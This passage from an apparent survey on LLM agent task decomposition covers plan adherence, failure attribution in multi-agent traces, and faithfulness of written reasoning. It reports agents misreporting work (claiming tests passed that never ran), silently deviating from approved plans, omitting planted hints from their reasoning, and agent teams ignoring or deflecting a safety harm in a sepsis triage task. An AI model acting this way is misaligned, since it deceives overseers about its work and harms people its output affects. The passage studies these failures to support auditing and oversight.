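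The notes transferred less well between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1 on web search without notes and 23.6 with notes about web search, but 11.4 with notes about long documents. The researchers wrote the notes from runs on SwarmBench itself, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test.

AOrchestra's developers similarly improve its orchestrator by running it repeatedly and rewriting its instructions based on how well it did and how much it spent.

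Written lessons don't always improve results enough to justify their cost. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, tested expert demonstrations and a library of skills that the model wrote for itself. The robots dropped fewer objects with demonstrations and grasped more reliably with the library, but neither addition clearly improved overall success. Both made every attempt more expensive by lengthening the context. The model practised each task only once, so more practice might have helped.

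### The approaches side by side

The table combines results from different experiments, so its ratings are judgements and not measurements on a common scale.

| | Hand-written rules | Prompted planning | Learned options | Trained orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | High: people write every rule or stage | Low: a prompt and a little code | Moderate: an environment and rewards | Moderate to high: practice tasks, tools and scoring |
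| **Training** | None | None | High: many attempts in each environment | High: every trial run includes the workers' costs |
| **Running** | Low for planning; model calls cost extra | Low for one call, high for many | Usually low: small networks | Can be lower than prompting |
| **Maintaining** | Edit the rules by hand | Edit the prompt or add lessons | Usually retrain | Update descriptions or retrain |
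| **Surprises during a run** | Only those with a branch | Good if the agent can replan | Good for small changes; no direct comparison | Good if it can plan during the run |
| **New kinds of task** | Poor until someone adds rules | Good, though plans may contain errors | Little evidence outside the training environment | Mixed |
| **New tools or workers** | Easy for a direct replacement | Easy to add, but long lists cause mistakes | Untested in these experiments | Good after varied training, otherwise uncertain |

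## What can a person see in a decomposition?

A person can usually read a decomposition if it is in words. Predicting what the same agent will write for the next task is much harder, and so is working out which subtask ruined a failed run. Interpretability therefore divides into four practical questions:

1. Can a person read the decomposition?
2. Can they predict it for a new task?
3. Can they check it before the agent acts?
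4. If the run fails, can they trace the failure to one subtask?

The answers below are judgements based on the systems described so far. Later sections cover whether agents follow their plans and whether their stated reasoning is faithful.

| | Hand-written rules | Prompted plans | Trained orchestrators | Subtasks stored as vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Yes, though a large set is hard to take in | Yes | Yes, if the subtasks are in words | No, people have to add labels after experiments |
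| **Predict** | Yes, by applying the rules to the new task | Roughly, because wording and chance affect the plan | Roughly, by studying many earlier plans | Only in situations like those already tested |
| **Check first** | Yes, for all runs at once, but only for faults someone has specified | One plan at a time, if the agent plans before acting | One plan at a time, if the orchestrator plans before acting | Barely, because nobody can compare raw numbers with the request |
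| **Trace a failure** | To a step, and often to the rule behind it | To a step, with frequent mistakes | To a step, but possibly among hundreds of subagents | To the moment a vector changed, but not to a stated purpose |

Rules make a decomposition easiest to inspect, but they show only the order of the steps, not what a language model does within each one. Researchers can still test a vector by inserting it and observing what changes, as Kobayashi and colleagues did.

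### One plan and the policy behind it

An agent's policy determines the plan it produces for each task. If the agent follows hand-written rules, the policy is the text of those rules. When a language model does the planning, whether prompted or trained, most of the policy is in the model's parameters, and each plan is a single sample of the policy's output.

The Conductor's two-step plan for the array puzzle was easy to follow, but that plan alone doesn't show when the Conductor will add a checking step or which models it avoids using as planners. Nielsen and colleagues found these patterns by comparing many plans from different stages of training.

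Suppose an orchestrator leaves out the final test on 5% of tasks. The chance that 20 randomly chosen plans all include the test is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a reader could easily miss the omission. With 60 plans, the chance falls to about 5%, but the larger sample helps only if future tasks resemble the sampled ones. If the orchestrator skips the test only when a bug report mentions a deadline, a sample without deadlines won't show the fault. In a rule-based system, a person could find the same fault by reading one branch.

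Software can help people study many runs. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a tool that labels passages of a trace with one of ten actions, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and with finer subcategories. They applied it to 100 runs each from several agents, including HyperAgent and SWE-agent, which both repair software. HyperAgent's labelled actions were 24.0% reasoning and 17.3% executing, while SWE-agent's were 15.7% reasoning and 29.5% executing. The two samples contained different bugs, which may explain some of the difference. Such a profile describes an agent's general habits, but a developer would still need to know which situations trigger them.

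A trained orchestrator's reward provides another clue. E³-Orch's reward shows that training favoured decisions that used fewer resources, but not what the model learned to do to earn the reward.

### Reviewing a plan before it runs

A plan written in words lets people step in early. Someone reviewing the plan for the calendar repair could notice that it has no test, or that it would convert every saved appointment to a new format. They probably couldn't tell that the fault is in an outdated library, because nobody has looked for the cause yet. If the agent chooses its subtasks as it goes, people have no complete plan to review and can only approve or reject individual actions.

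*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning and in execution. The agent could work well when its plan was good and people got involved in execution where necessary. But people misjudged how far to trust the agent when its plan merely looked plausible. This suggests that approving a plan at the start is not a sufficient safeguard.

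The model-written plan grades in Oota and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion, since they barely predicted success. Still, Sun and colleagues got an improvement from a strong model's criticism, which suggests that review can help if the reviewer finds real faults. To separate better results from greater trust, a study has to measure both and include some plans with known mistakes.

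### What a trace has to record

After a run, the plan is only part of the evidence, and the orchestrator's own record omits most of the subagents' work. Zhang proposes recording a multi-agent run as a graph of events, with links showing which events led to others. The events include orchestrator decisions, the creation of subagents, messages, tool calls, returned results and the combining of results. The record also includes costs and any human intervention.

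Here is an invented trace of the calendar repair:

| Event | Type | Agent | What happened | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision | Orchestrator | Investigate the code and the error log in parallel | – |
| 2 | Spawn | Orchestrator | Create subagents A and B | 1 |
| 3 | Delegation | Orchestrator to A | Check whether the date code causes the crash | 2 |
| 4 | Delegation | Orchestrator to B | Find the source of the error in the log | 2 |
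| 5 | Tool call | A | Run the date code on 29 February: it works | 3 |
| 6 | Tool call | B | Open the log: the error comes from a library | 4 |
| 7 | Return | A | The date code works correctly | 5 |
| 8 | Return | B | The date library is outdated | 6 |
| 9 | Aggregation | Orchestrator | Conclude that the date code needs a patch | 7, 8 |

The repair will fail because of a mistake at event 9. Both subagents returned the right information, but the orchestrator drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams whose members keep separate contexts, and its category for this kind of problem is "delegation without integration".

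An auditor can reach this conclusion only if the trace records what the orchestrator received before event 9. Without that record, the auditor can't rule out that B's report was lost on the way. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded each step's full input, output and tool results, along with the agents' prompts and the system's design. A diagnostic agent then tried to find the component and step responsible for each failure.

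| What the diagnostic agent could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs, without prompts or system design | 57% | 23% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |

Full records can contain passwords or private messages. Zhang's format deals with this by storing a reference to each piece of text instead of the text itself, so a company can publish the structure of a run without its contents. An outside auditor would then see that B returned something to the orchestrator, but not what it was.

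### Locating the agent and step at fault

Two projects from 2025 shaped research on diagnosing failed runs. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures by type, and the Who&When benchmark tests whether a model can locate the error in a run.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST, which groups 14 types of failure into three categories. System design issues include breaking the task's instructions and having no clear condition for stopping. Inter-agent misalignment includes drifting off the task and ignoring another agent's input. Task verification failures are missing or incorrect checks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 traces, about 42% of failures were system design issues, 37% were inter-agent misalignment and 21% were task verification failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes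 a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. MAST is most useful here because its categories match places where a designer can add a check: the instructions, the handoffs and the final result.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The original methods for finding the agent and step give a model the whole trace at once, show it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve the section to search.

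*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results among the methods compared here. DeFA first works out which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the run, and estimates which correction would have led to success. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent misread the table at step 16 and left *Demon Slayer* out of a top ten. The error became visible only at step 19, where the final count was wrong, but DeFA correctly traced it to step 16.

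The table shows results with the model GLM-5.2. The last two columns are for part of a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| CockpitHAT | 63.6% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
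| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, DeFA still named the wrong step in almost half of the runs. Its advantage is mostly in precision. It came within three steps of the right answer 71.7% of the time, but simply giving the model the whole trace achieved 68.5%. (A rival method, EMFA, also led its own comparison on Who&When, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), but Deng and colleagues didn't test it.)

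The higher scores on Who&When Pro were measured on failures that its developers created. They replayed the start of a successful run, inserted an error and let the run continue. They kept only the runs that failed as a result, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the labels more reliable, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in the benchmark that a model could use to locate an error without checking the work.

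People don't always agree on which component or step caused a failure either. When experts independently labelled the runs collected by Chen and colleagues, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Which step gets blamed also depends on the definition of blame. Suppose a subagent writes a bad calendar patch at step 4, and a reviewer approves it at step 6. Under Who&When's definition, step 4 is to blame, because correcting that mistake would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame step 6, because the run was still recoverable until the reviewer approved the patch. A developer might reasonably want to fix both steps.

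### Testing a suspected cause

A person reading a finished trace can see that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that MAST's verification failures also appear often in successful runs. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should return to that point, change only the suspected cause and run the agent again.

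ChainSWE had coding agents repair several bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair began from a clean, correct copy, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. The comparison changed the starting files, so it gives much better evidence that earlier mistakes cause later failures than a label on a trace would.

Reruns also help locate individual errors. Chen and colleagues let their diagnostic agent restart a run from a suspected step and test a correction, which raised its accuracy in finding the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. In both cases, the agent knew the task's correct answer. Without it, accuracy with reruns was 27.6%.

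A rerun is reliable only if it restores everything that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed procedure. Five copies of each saved state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores had matched even before this change, so comparing scores alone would have missed the problem.

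### Why agents in teams check less

Some failures don't belong to any one subtask. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it into eight parts for eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program had to treat at least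 27 of those 28 to reach 95%. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

The teams usually chose less safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave.

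To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and check whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents that saw the harm said that another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. Staying within an assigned subtask is often sensible, but here it could leave no agent responsible for the whole program.

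Across the five models, the single agent's safety score averaged 24.1 points higher than the team's. When the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted repair, the gap shrank to 3.9 points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so most of that gap has some other cause.

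The researchers also tried changing the team. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Manager writes a safety document first | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder becomes safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| *Use a single agent instead* | *+24.1* | *+12.4* |

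The gains from the group chat in the sepsis task and from the safety lead in the news task could be due to chance. The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file, including other coders' work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and the researchers infer that it instead made the agents more cautious within their own parts.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for that safety did not reliably help either. The combination of a document and a lead also worked best in a third experiment, in which teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. All the teams used Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

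A person could review the manager's eight subtasks, find each one clear and sensible, and still miss this problem. To catch it, they would also need to check whether a subtask tests the combined program and whether an agent has the authority to fix any faults that test reveals.

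## Do agents carry out the plans they display?

Agents often depart from their plans when no software enforces the steps. Oota and colleagues gave agents a plan to read and then let them choose their own actions. Between 12% and 68% of runs kept all the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the benchmark. A person may therefore approve a plan that the agent won't follow. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, though, because some plans turn out to be wrong once the work begins.

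### Scoring a run against its plan

The plan for the calendar bug has four steps: locate the fault, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. A thorough agent might search twice before it finds the fault, then complete the other three steps in order. A hasty agent might locate the fault, patch it and stop without running any tests.

The simplest measure, a formula in the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), is misleading here. It compares the plan and the run position by position, then divides the number of matches by the length of the shorter one. The thorough agent's extra search shifts every later step, so it matches only one position in four, while the hasty agent matches one in two and scores higher.

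*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) instead uses the longest series of planned steps that occurs in the planned order, even if other actions come in between. By this measure, the thorough agent scores 4 out of 4 and the hasty one 2 out of 4. Oota and colleagues also allow extra actions, but they count a plan's structure as preserved only if every step their software can check appears in order.

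In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues combine three measures:

```
coverage = planned phases that appear / all planned phases
order    = most phases that first appear in the planned order / all planned phases
fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned kinds of phase)
score    = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

In one run, the agent spent three steps locating a fault, edited the code and submitted a patch that didn't fix the bug. It skipped reproduction and validation, two of the plan's four phases, so its coverage was 0.5. Only two of the four phases appeared in the right order, so its order score was also 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity was 1. The overall score was (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

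Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order, so it lowers the score more than doing a phase in the wrong place. Another failed run, in which the agent wrote its test before it looked for the fault, would score 0.91. Running the program's existing tests is good practice, but it lowers an otherwise perfect score to 0.93 because the plan doesn't mention it.

| Measure | Thorough agent | Hasty agent |
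|---|---|---|
| Position by position | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Longest series in order | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Coverage, order and fidelity | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Every step in order | Yes | No |

None of these measures depends on how well the agent did each step. A test that checks nothing still counts as reproduction.

### One repair plan in eight versions

Liu and colleagues applied their score to 21,120 runs of the bug-repair agent SWE-agent. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model. The plan was only advice in the system prompt.

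With the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently followed all four phases in order, but it also ran existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance overall.

Successful runs had higher scores than failed ones with Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, while the other two models showed no reliable difference. This is weak evidence that following the plan causes success, since a hard bug can also keep an agent from ever reaching validation. Changing the plan itself is a better test:

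| Change to the plan | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | Fewer with every model, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Remove reproduction | Fewer |
| Remove validation | Many fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Add existing tests at the start and end | Fewer with DeepSeek-V3, little change with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Add a summary at the end | Little change |
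| Put the patch before reproduction | Moderately fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, no clear change with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | More with every model |

The middle five rows leave out DeepSeek-R1, which often failed for a different reason. With several of the altered plans, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended. This happened on 349 bugs when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when it included a summary.

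An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell back on habits from training, which included writing some reproduction tests. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, they wrote these tests less consistently. The agents were therefore responding to the plan, even though it made their work worse. DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that agents respond to plans, since it followed the standard plan least closely but still performed much worse when the researchers removed it.

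The agents didn't follow every change to the plan. When the plan put the patch before the test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan works best when it fits the way a model already approaches the task.

The researchers also tested the models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that is less likely to have appeared in training data. Compliance fell by an average of 13%. The DeepSeek models in particular kept going back and forth between searching and patching without reaching validation. But this result comes from only 31 bugs, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model could fix with the standard plan.

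### Long plans rarely survive intact

Oota and colleagues tested agents' self-written plans on ALFWorld (simulated household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified. The agent wrote a plan, kept it in its context and then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop, with nothing to enforce the steps. The table shows how often the agents kept the plan's structure, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

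| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 53–92% | 62–73% | 33–48% | 66–85% |
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 59–69% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 40–64% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 18–52% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 5–33% |
| All plans | 22–27% | 28–45% | 12–25% | 42–68% |

The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, 22% to 45%, which leaves out WebArena and the 12% that Gemma-4-26B scored on SWE-bench Verified. Some groups of longer plans are also very small.

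Part of the decline comes from the compounding errors described earlier, because a single missed step makes the whole plan count as broken. An agent that followed each step 85% of the time would follow 61% of three-step plans in full, but only 20% of ten-step plans. This effect of length also complicates comparisons between kinds of plan. On ALFWorld, agents followed 1% to 11% of plans with subgoals in full, compared with 31% to 49% of plans meant for step-by-step revision, but the plans with subgoals were also about twice as long.

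These percentages are also approximate because judges can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. Their agreement score was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the software's agreement with each of them was about the same. For example, it can be hard to tell whether an agent that picks up two pillows at once has followed a plan to fetch them one at a time.

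### What enforcing a plan changes

Oota and colleagues then replaced the ReAct loop with four executors, one for each of the planning patterns described earlier. In these executors, ordinary software determines the control flow, for example by starting each subtask in turn. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in context | Enforced, model picks the pattern | Enforced, best single pattern |
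|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

The paper's main results compare the unenforced plan with the last column. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Both results use the best pattern for each benchmark, which the researchers could identify only by trying all four. The gains were smaller when the model picked the pattern itself.

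The ALFWorld result also provides little evidence about the value of sticking to a plan. The best pattern there was search, which carries out about three complete plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best outcome. Those plans are alternatives, so they have no common order to preserve. Three runs without a plan, with the same kind of judge, reached 52.6%, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, three such runs without a plan reached 41.0%, so extra attempts alone can match much of the improvement there.

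A fairer test of enforcement is the fixed-plan executor, which carries out one plan in order and never revises it. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48.0% with the unenforced plan to 55.6% with the executor on ALFWorld, and from 36.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Gemma-4-26B gained far more, rising from 15.3% to 51.5% on ALFWorld and from 12.6% to 24.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Enforcement may therefore help most with models that do badly in an ordinary loop.

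In the enforced runs, the software makes the agent follow its plan's structure, so a perfect score on the order check would reflect the software rather than the model. Oota and colleagues therefore left these runs out of the check. An agent can also follow the plan's order without finishing the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, the orchestrator with workers completed only 16% of its planned subtasks with DeepSeek and 27% with Qwen3.6-35B before reaching its limits, but it still fixed more bugs than any other pattern.

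### Choosing the wrong pattern

An agent can carry out its plan exactly and still fail because the kind of plan doesn't suit the task. As an earlier section explained, letting the model choose a pattern for each task usually did worse than using the single best pattern for every task.

Oota and colleagues tested whether the models matched their choice of pattern to the individual task. They shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times each pattern appeared the same. If the model had been matching patterns to tasks, its real choices should have beaten the shuffled ones. The real choices did between 2.5 percentage points worse and 0.9 points better, and none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark showed a reliable advantage. The models seem to favor certain patterns regardless of the task.

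Reasoning at length before choosing a pattern didn't consistently help. It lowered DeepSeek's success from 72.1% to 65.6% on ALFWorld and from 46.0% to 38.4% on WebArena. Eight worked examples of tasks and suitable patterns helped more, raising success on ALFWorld from 65.6% to 81.2%, but no other benchmark gained more than 5.4 points. A developer who can first try the patterns on sample tasks would do better to pick one for the whole job.

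### Does the plan still influence the model?

Agents may drift from a plan because it has less influence on the model as the context fills up with other text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-70B do ALFWorld chores and asked it for a plan before its second action. Just before each later action, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of 8,192 numbers that represents its current computation at a given layer. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request for a plan or the model's answer, and compared the two states:

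```
difference = 1 − cosine similarity (state with plan, state without plan)
```

The difference is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Over 80 tasks and 15 layers, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068.

This doesn't show that the model forgot its plan. Suppose the plan is to take a mug and heat it. Once the agent has taken the mug and written that it will heat the mug next, both histories include that text. The replay that was supposed to lack the plan then contains its content, which makes the two states more alike.

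The large difference at the first action is also hard to interpret, because the history with the plan is longer and contains an extra exchange. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they lack the controls to separate these effects from the plan's meaning, which would be replacing the plan with filler of the same length, shuffling its steps, rewording it and removing parts of it. The pattern isn't universal, since the difference grew over the run to about 0.13 in 15 tasks with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

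In a separate test, Mehta and Datta deleted old messages to see what the agent needed. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, and 20.7% with those and the plan. It had lost its earlier observations, such as where it had seen a mug, and the plan couldn't replace them. Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't calculate the uncertainty in these figures.

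Repeatedly putting the plan back into the context made almost no difference on 30 other chores, whereas Liu and colleagues' reminders helped with bug repair. This may be because a household chore is short, while a repair can fill the context with code and error messages that distract the agent from the remaining phases.

### When leaving the plan is good judgement

One objection to these findings is that a capable agent should abandon a bad plan. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that people use plans as resources but do not let plans control what they do. On this view, a low adherence score may just mean that the agent learned something along the way.

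Removing the plan lowered the total number of bugs fixed, but Liu and colleagues found some bugs that agents fixed only without it. Between 4 and 16 such bugs remained for each model after repeated runs to rule out chance. When agents had the plan, they wrote incorrect reproduction tests and kept changing their patches to pass them, whereas without it they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The models may have remembered some of these fixes from training, though, so the cases don't prove good judgement. Liu and colleagues write that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial", and they recommend using their compliance score as a warning sign instead of a target.

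Agents also depart from their plans in real coding sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 2,646 sessions in which they could recover both a plan and a record of the agent's actions, and found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. How far an agent departed from its plan was unrelated to whether the developer later changed or removed its code. But the study sorted all actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as following its plan, so the analysis could have missed some harmful departures.

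Users complain much more about agents that leave a plan than about agents that follow it too rigidly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 failure reports from Reddit posts for *Babysitting AI Agents*. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent departed from an approved or expected course of action, and in 0.5% it failed to adapt when circumstances changed. People post about what annoys them, so these figures don't show how often either failure happens. The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, which may mean that newer models follow them better.

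A fair judgement has to consider why the agent departed from its plan. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), agents play a game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out, and software records which player the evidence points to. The paper distinguishes between agents that vote against that evidence for no clear reason, which is harmful, agents that are justified because they have better information from elsewhere, and werewolves that vote against a teammate to look innocent.

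In the calendar repair, the agent would be justified in updating a library after learning from the error log that it is outdated, but not in dropping the final test because its context is full of error messages. Both changes lower the adherence score.

A user may also have approved a plan for reasons the agent doesn't know. If the plan was to leave saved appointments unchanged, an agent that converts them to a new format has broken an agreement, even if its method is technically better.

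### Recorded replanning and silent deviation

An agent can change its plan openly. The record might look like this:

```
Plan 1   locate, reproduce, patch the date code, validate
Step 5   the error log traces the crash to an outdated library
Plan 2   locate, reproduce, update the library, validate
         changed: subtask 3   reason: step 5   approved by: user
Step 6   update the library
```

In a silent deviation, the agent updates the library while still displaying Plan 1. The repair is the same, but a person watching can't tell whether the agent found new evidence or lost track of its task. They also have no chance to object before the agent acts.

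Agents' final reports often fail to show where they departed from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions implied by each agent's closing message with its plan and with the log of its tool calls. When agents had followed their plans, the messages matched the log. The further agents had departed from their plans, the more the messages resembled the abandoned plan. In one message, an agent stated that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a subagent plans to verify its data, skips that step and then reports having done it. Neither finding shows that the agents intended to deceive, but anyone who read only the plan and the final message in the test example would believe that the tests had run.

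A recorded change to a plan is useful only if the agent writes it before acting on it, cites the evidence that prompted it and keeps the old plan. The record also needs protection from later editing, which *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists among five conditions for a sound audit, along with being able to recover what the agent did and work out who was responsible. The record of tool calls should come from the software's own log, because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong.

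Adherence scores are harder to interpret when agents are allowed to revise their plans. If an evaluator compares each action with the latest version of the plan, an agent can get a perfect score by rewriting the plan before every step. On ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues' step-by-step replanner completed 100% of its planned steps with all three models but succeeded at only 55% to 66% of the tasks. An evaluator also needs to count the revisions and check whether any of them removed a test or limit that the user had approved. If an agent says it changed its plan because a library was outdated, the log can confirm that the library was outdated, but not that this led the model to change the plan.

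## Does a written decomposition show how the answer was reached?

A written decomposition doesn't reliably show how the answer was reached. An agent can write sensible subtasks, carry out each in order, and still get its answer from something that isn't in any of them. Answering each subquestion in a separate context reduces this problem but lowers accuracy somewhat. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

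Suppose the user who reports the calendar crash adds that the lead developer suspects the date library. The agent locates the fault, reproduces it, patches it and validates the patch, and it writes that the error log points to the library. The agent may have reached that conclusion from the log, or it may have accepted the developer's suspicion from the start and read an ambiguous log to match. The plan would be the same in either case, with a perfect plan adherence score. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to delete the remark and run the agent again.

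### Three ways to test written reasoning

Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with what the model wrote. Researchers instead change the text and see whether the answer changes:

- **Cut the reasoning short.** The model has to answer after reading only part of its own reasoning. If it gives the same answer anyway, it probably didn't need the rest.
- **Insert an error.** The researchers put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and ask for the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its steps.
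- **Plant a hint.** The researchers add something that favours a wrong answer, such as a user's opinion. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning leaves out the real cause.

A model can do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. For example, if the developer's remark changes how the agent reads the log, the answer depends on the written steps, but those steps omit the remark.

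### Separate contexts and their cost

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues ran all three tests on a model from the Claude 1.3 family. They compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one context. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a new context without the original question.

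For example, one question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model generated subquestions about when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004 from separate calls, and combined the answers in a final call.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cut reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
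| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a hint, average of two kinds | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts did best on every test of faithfulness but worst on accuracy. Some of the accuracy was lost because some subquestions made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion instead of rewording it, and again got no useful answer.

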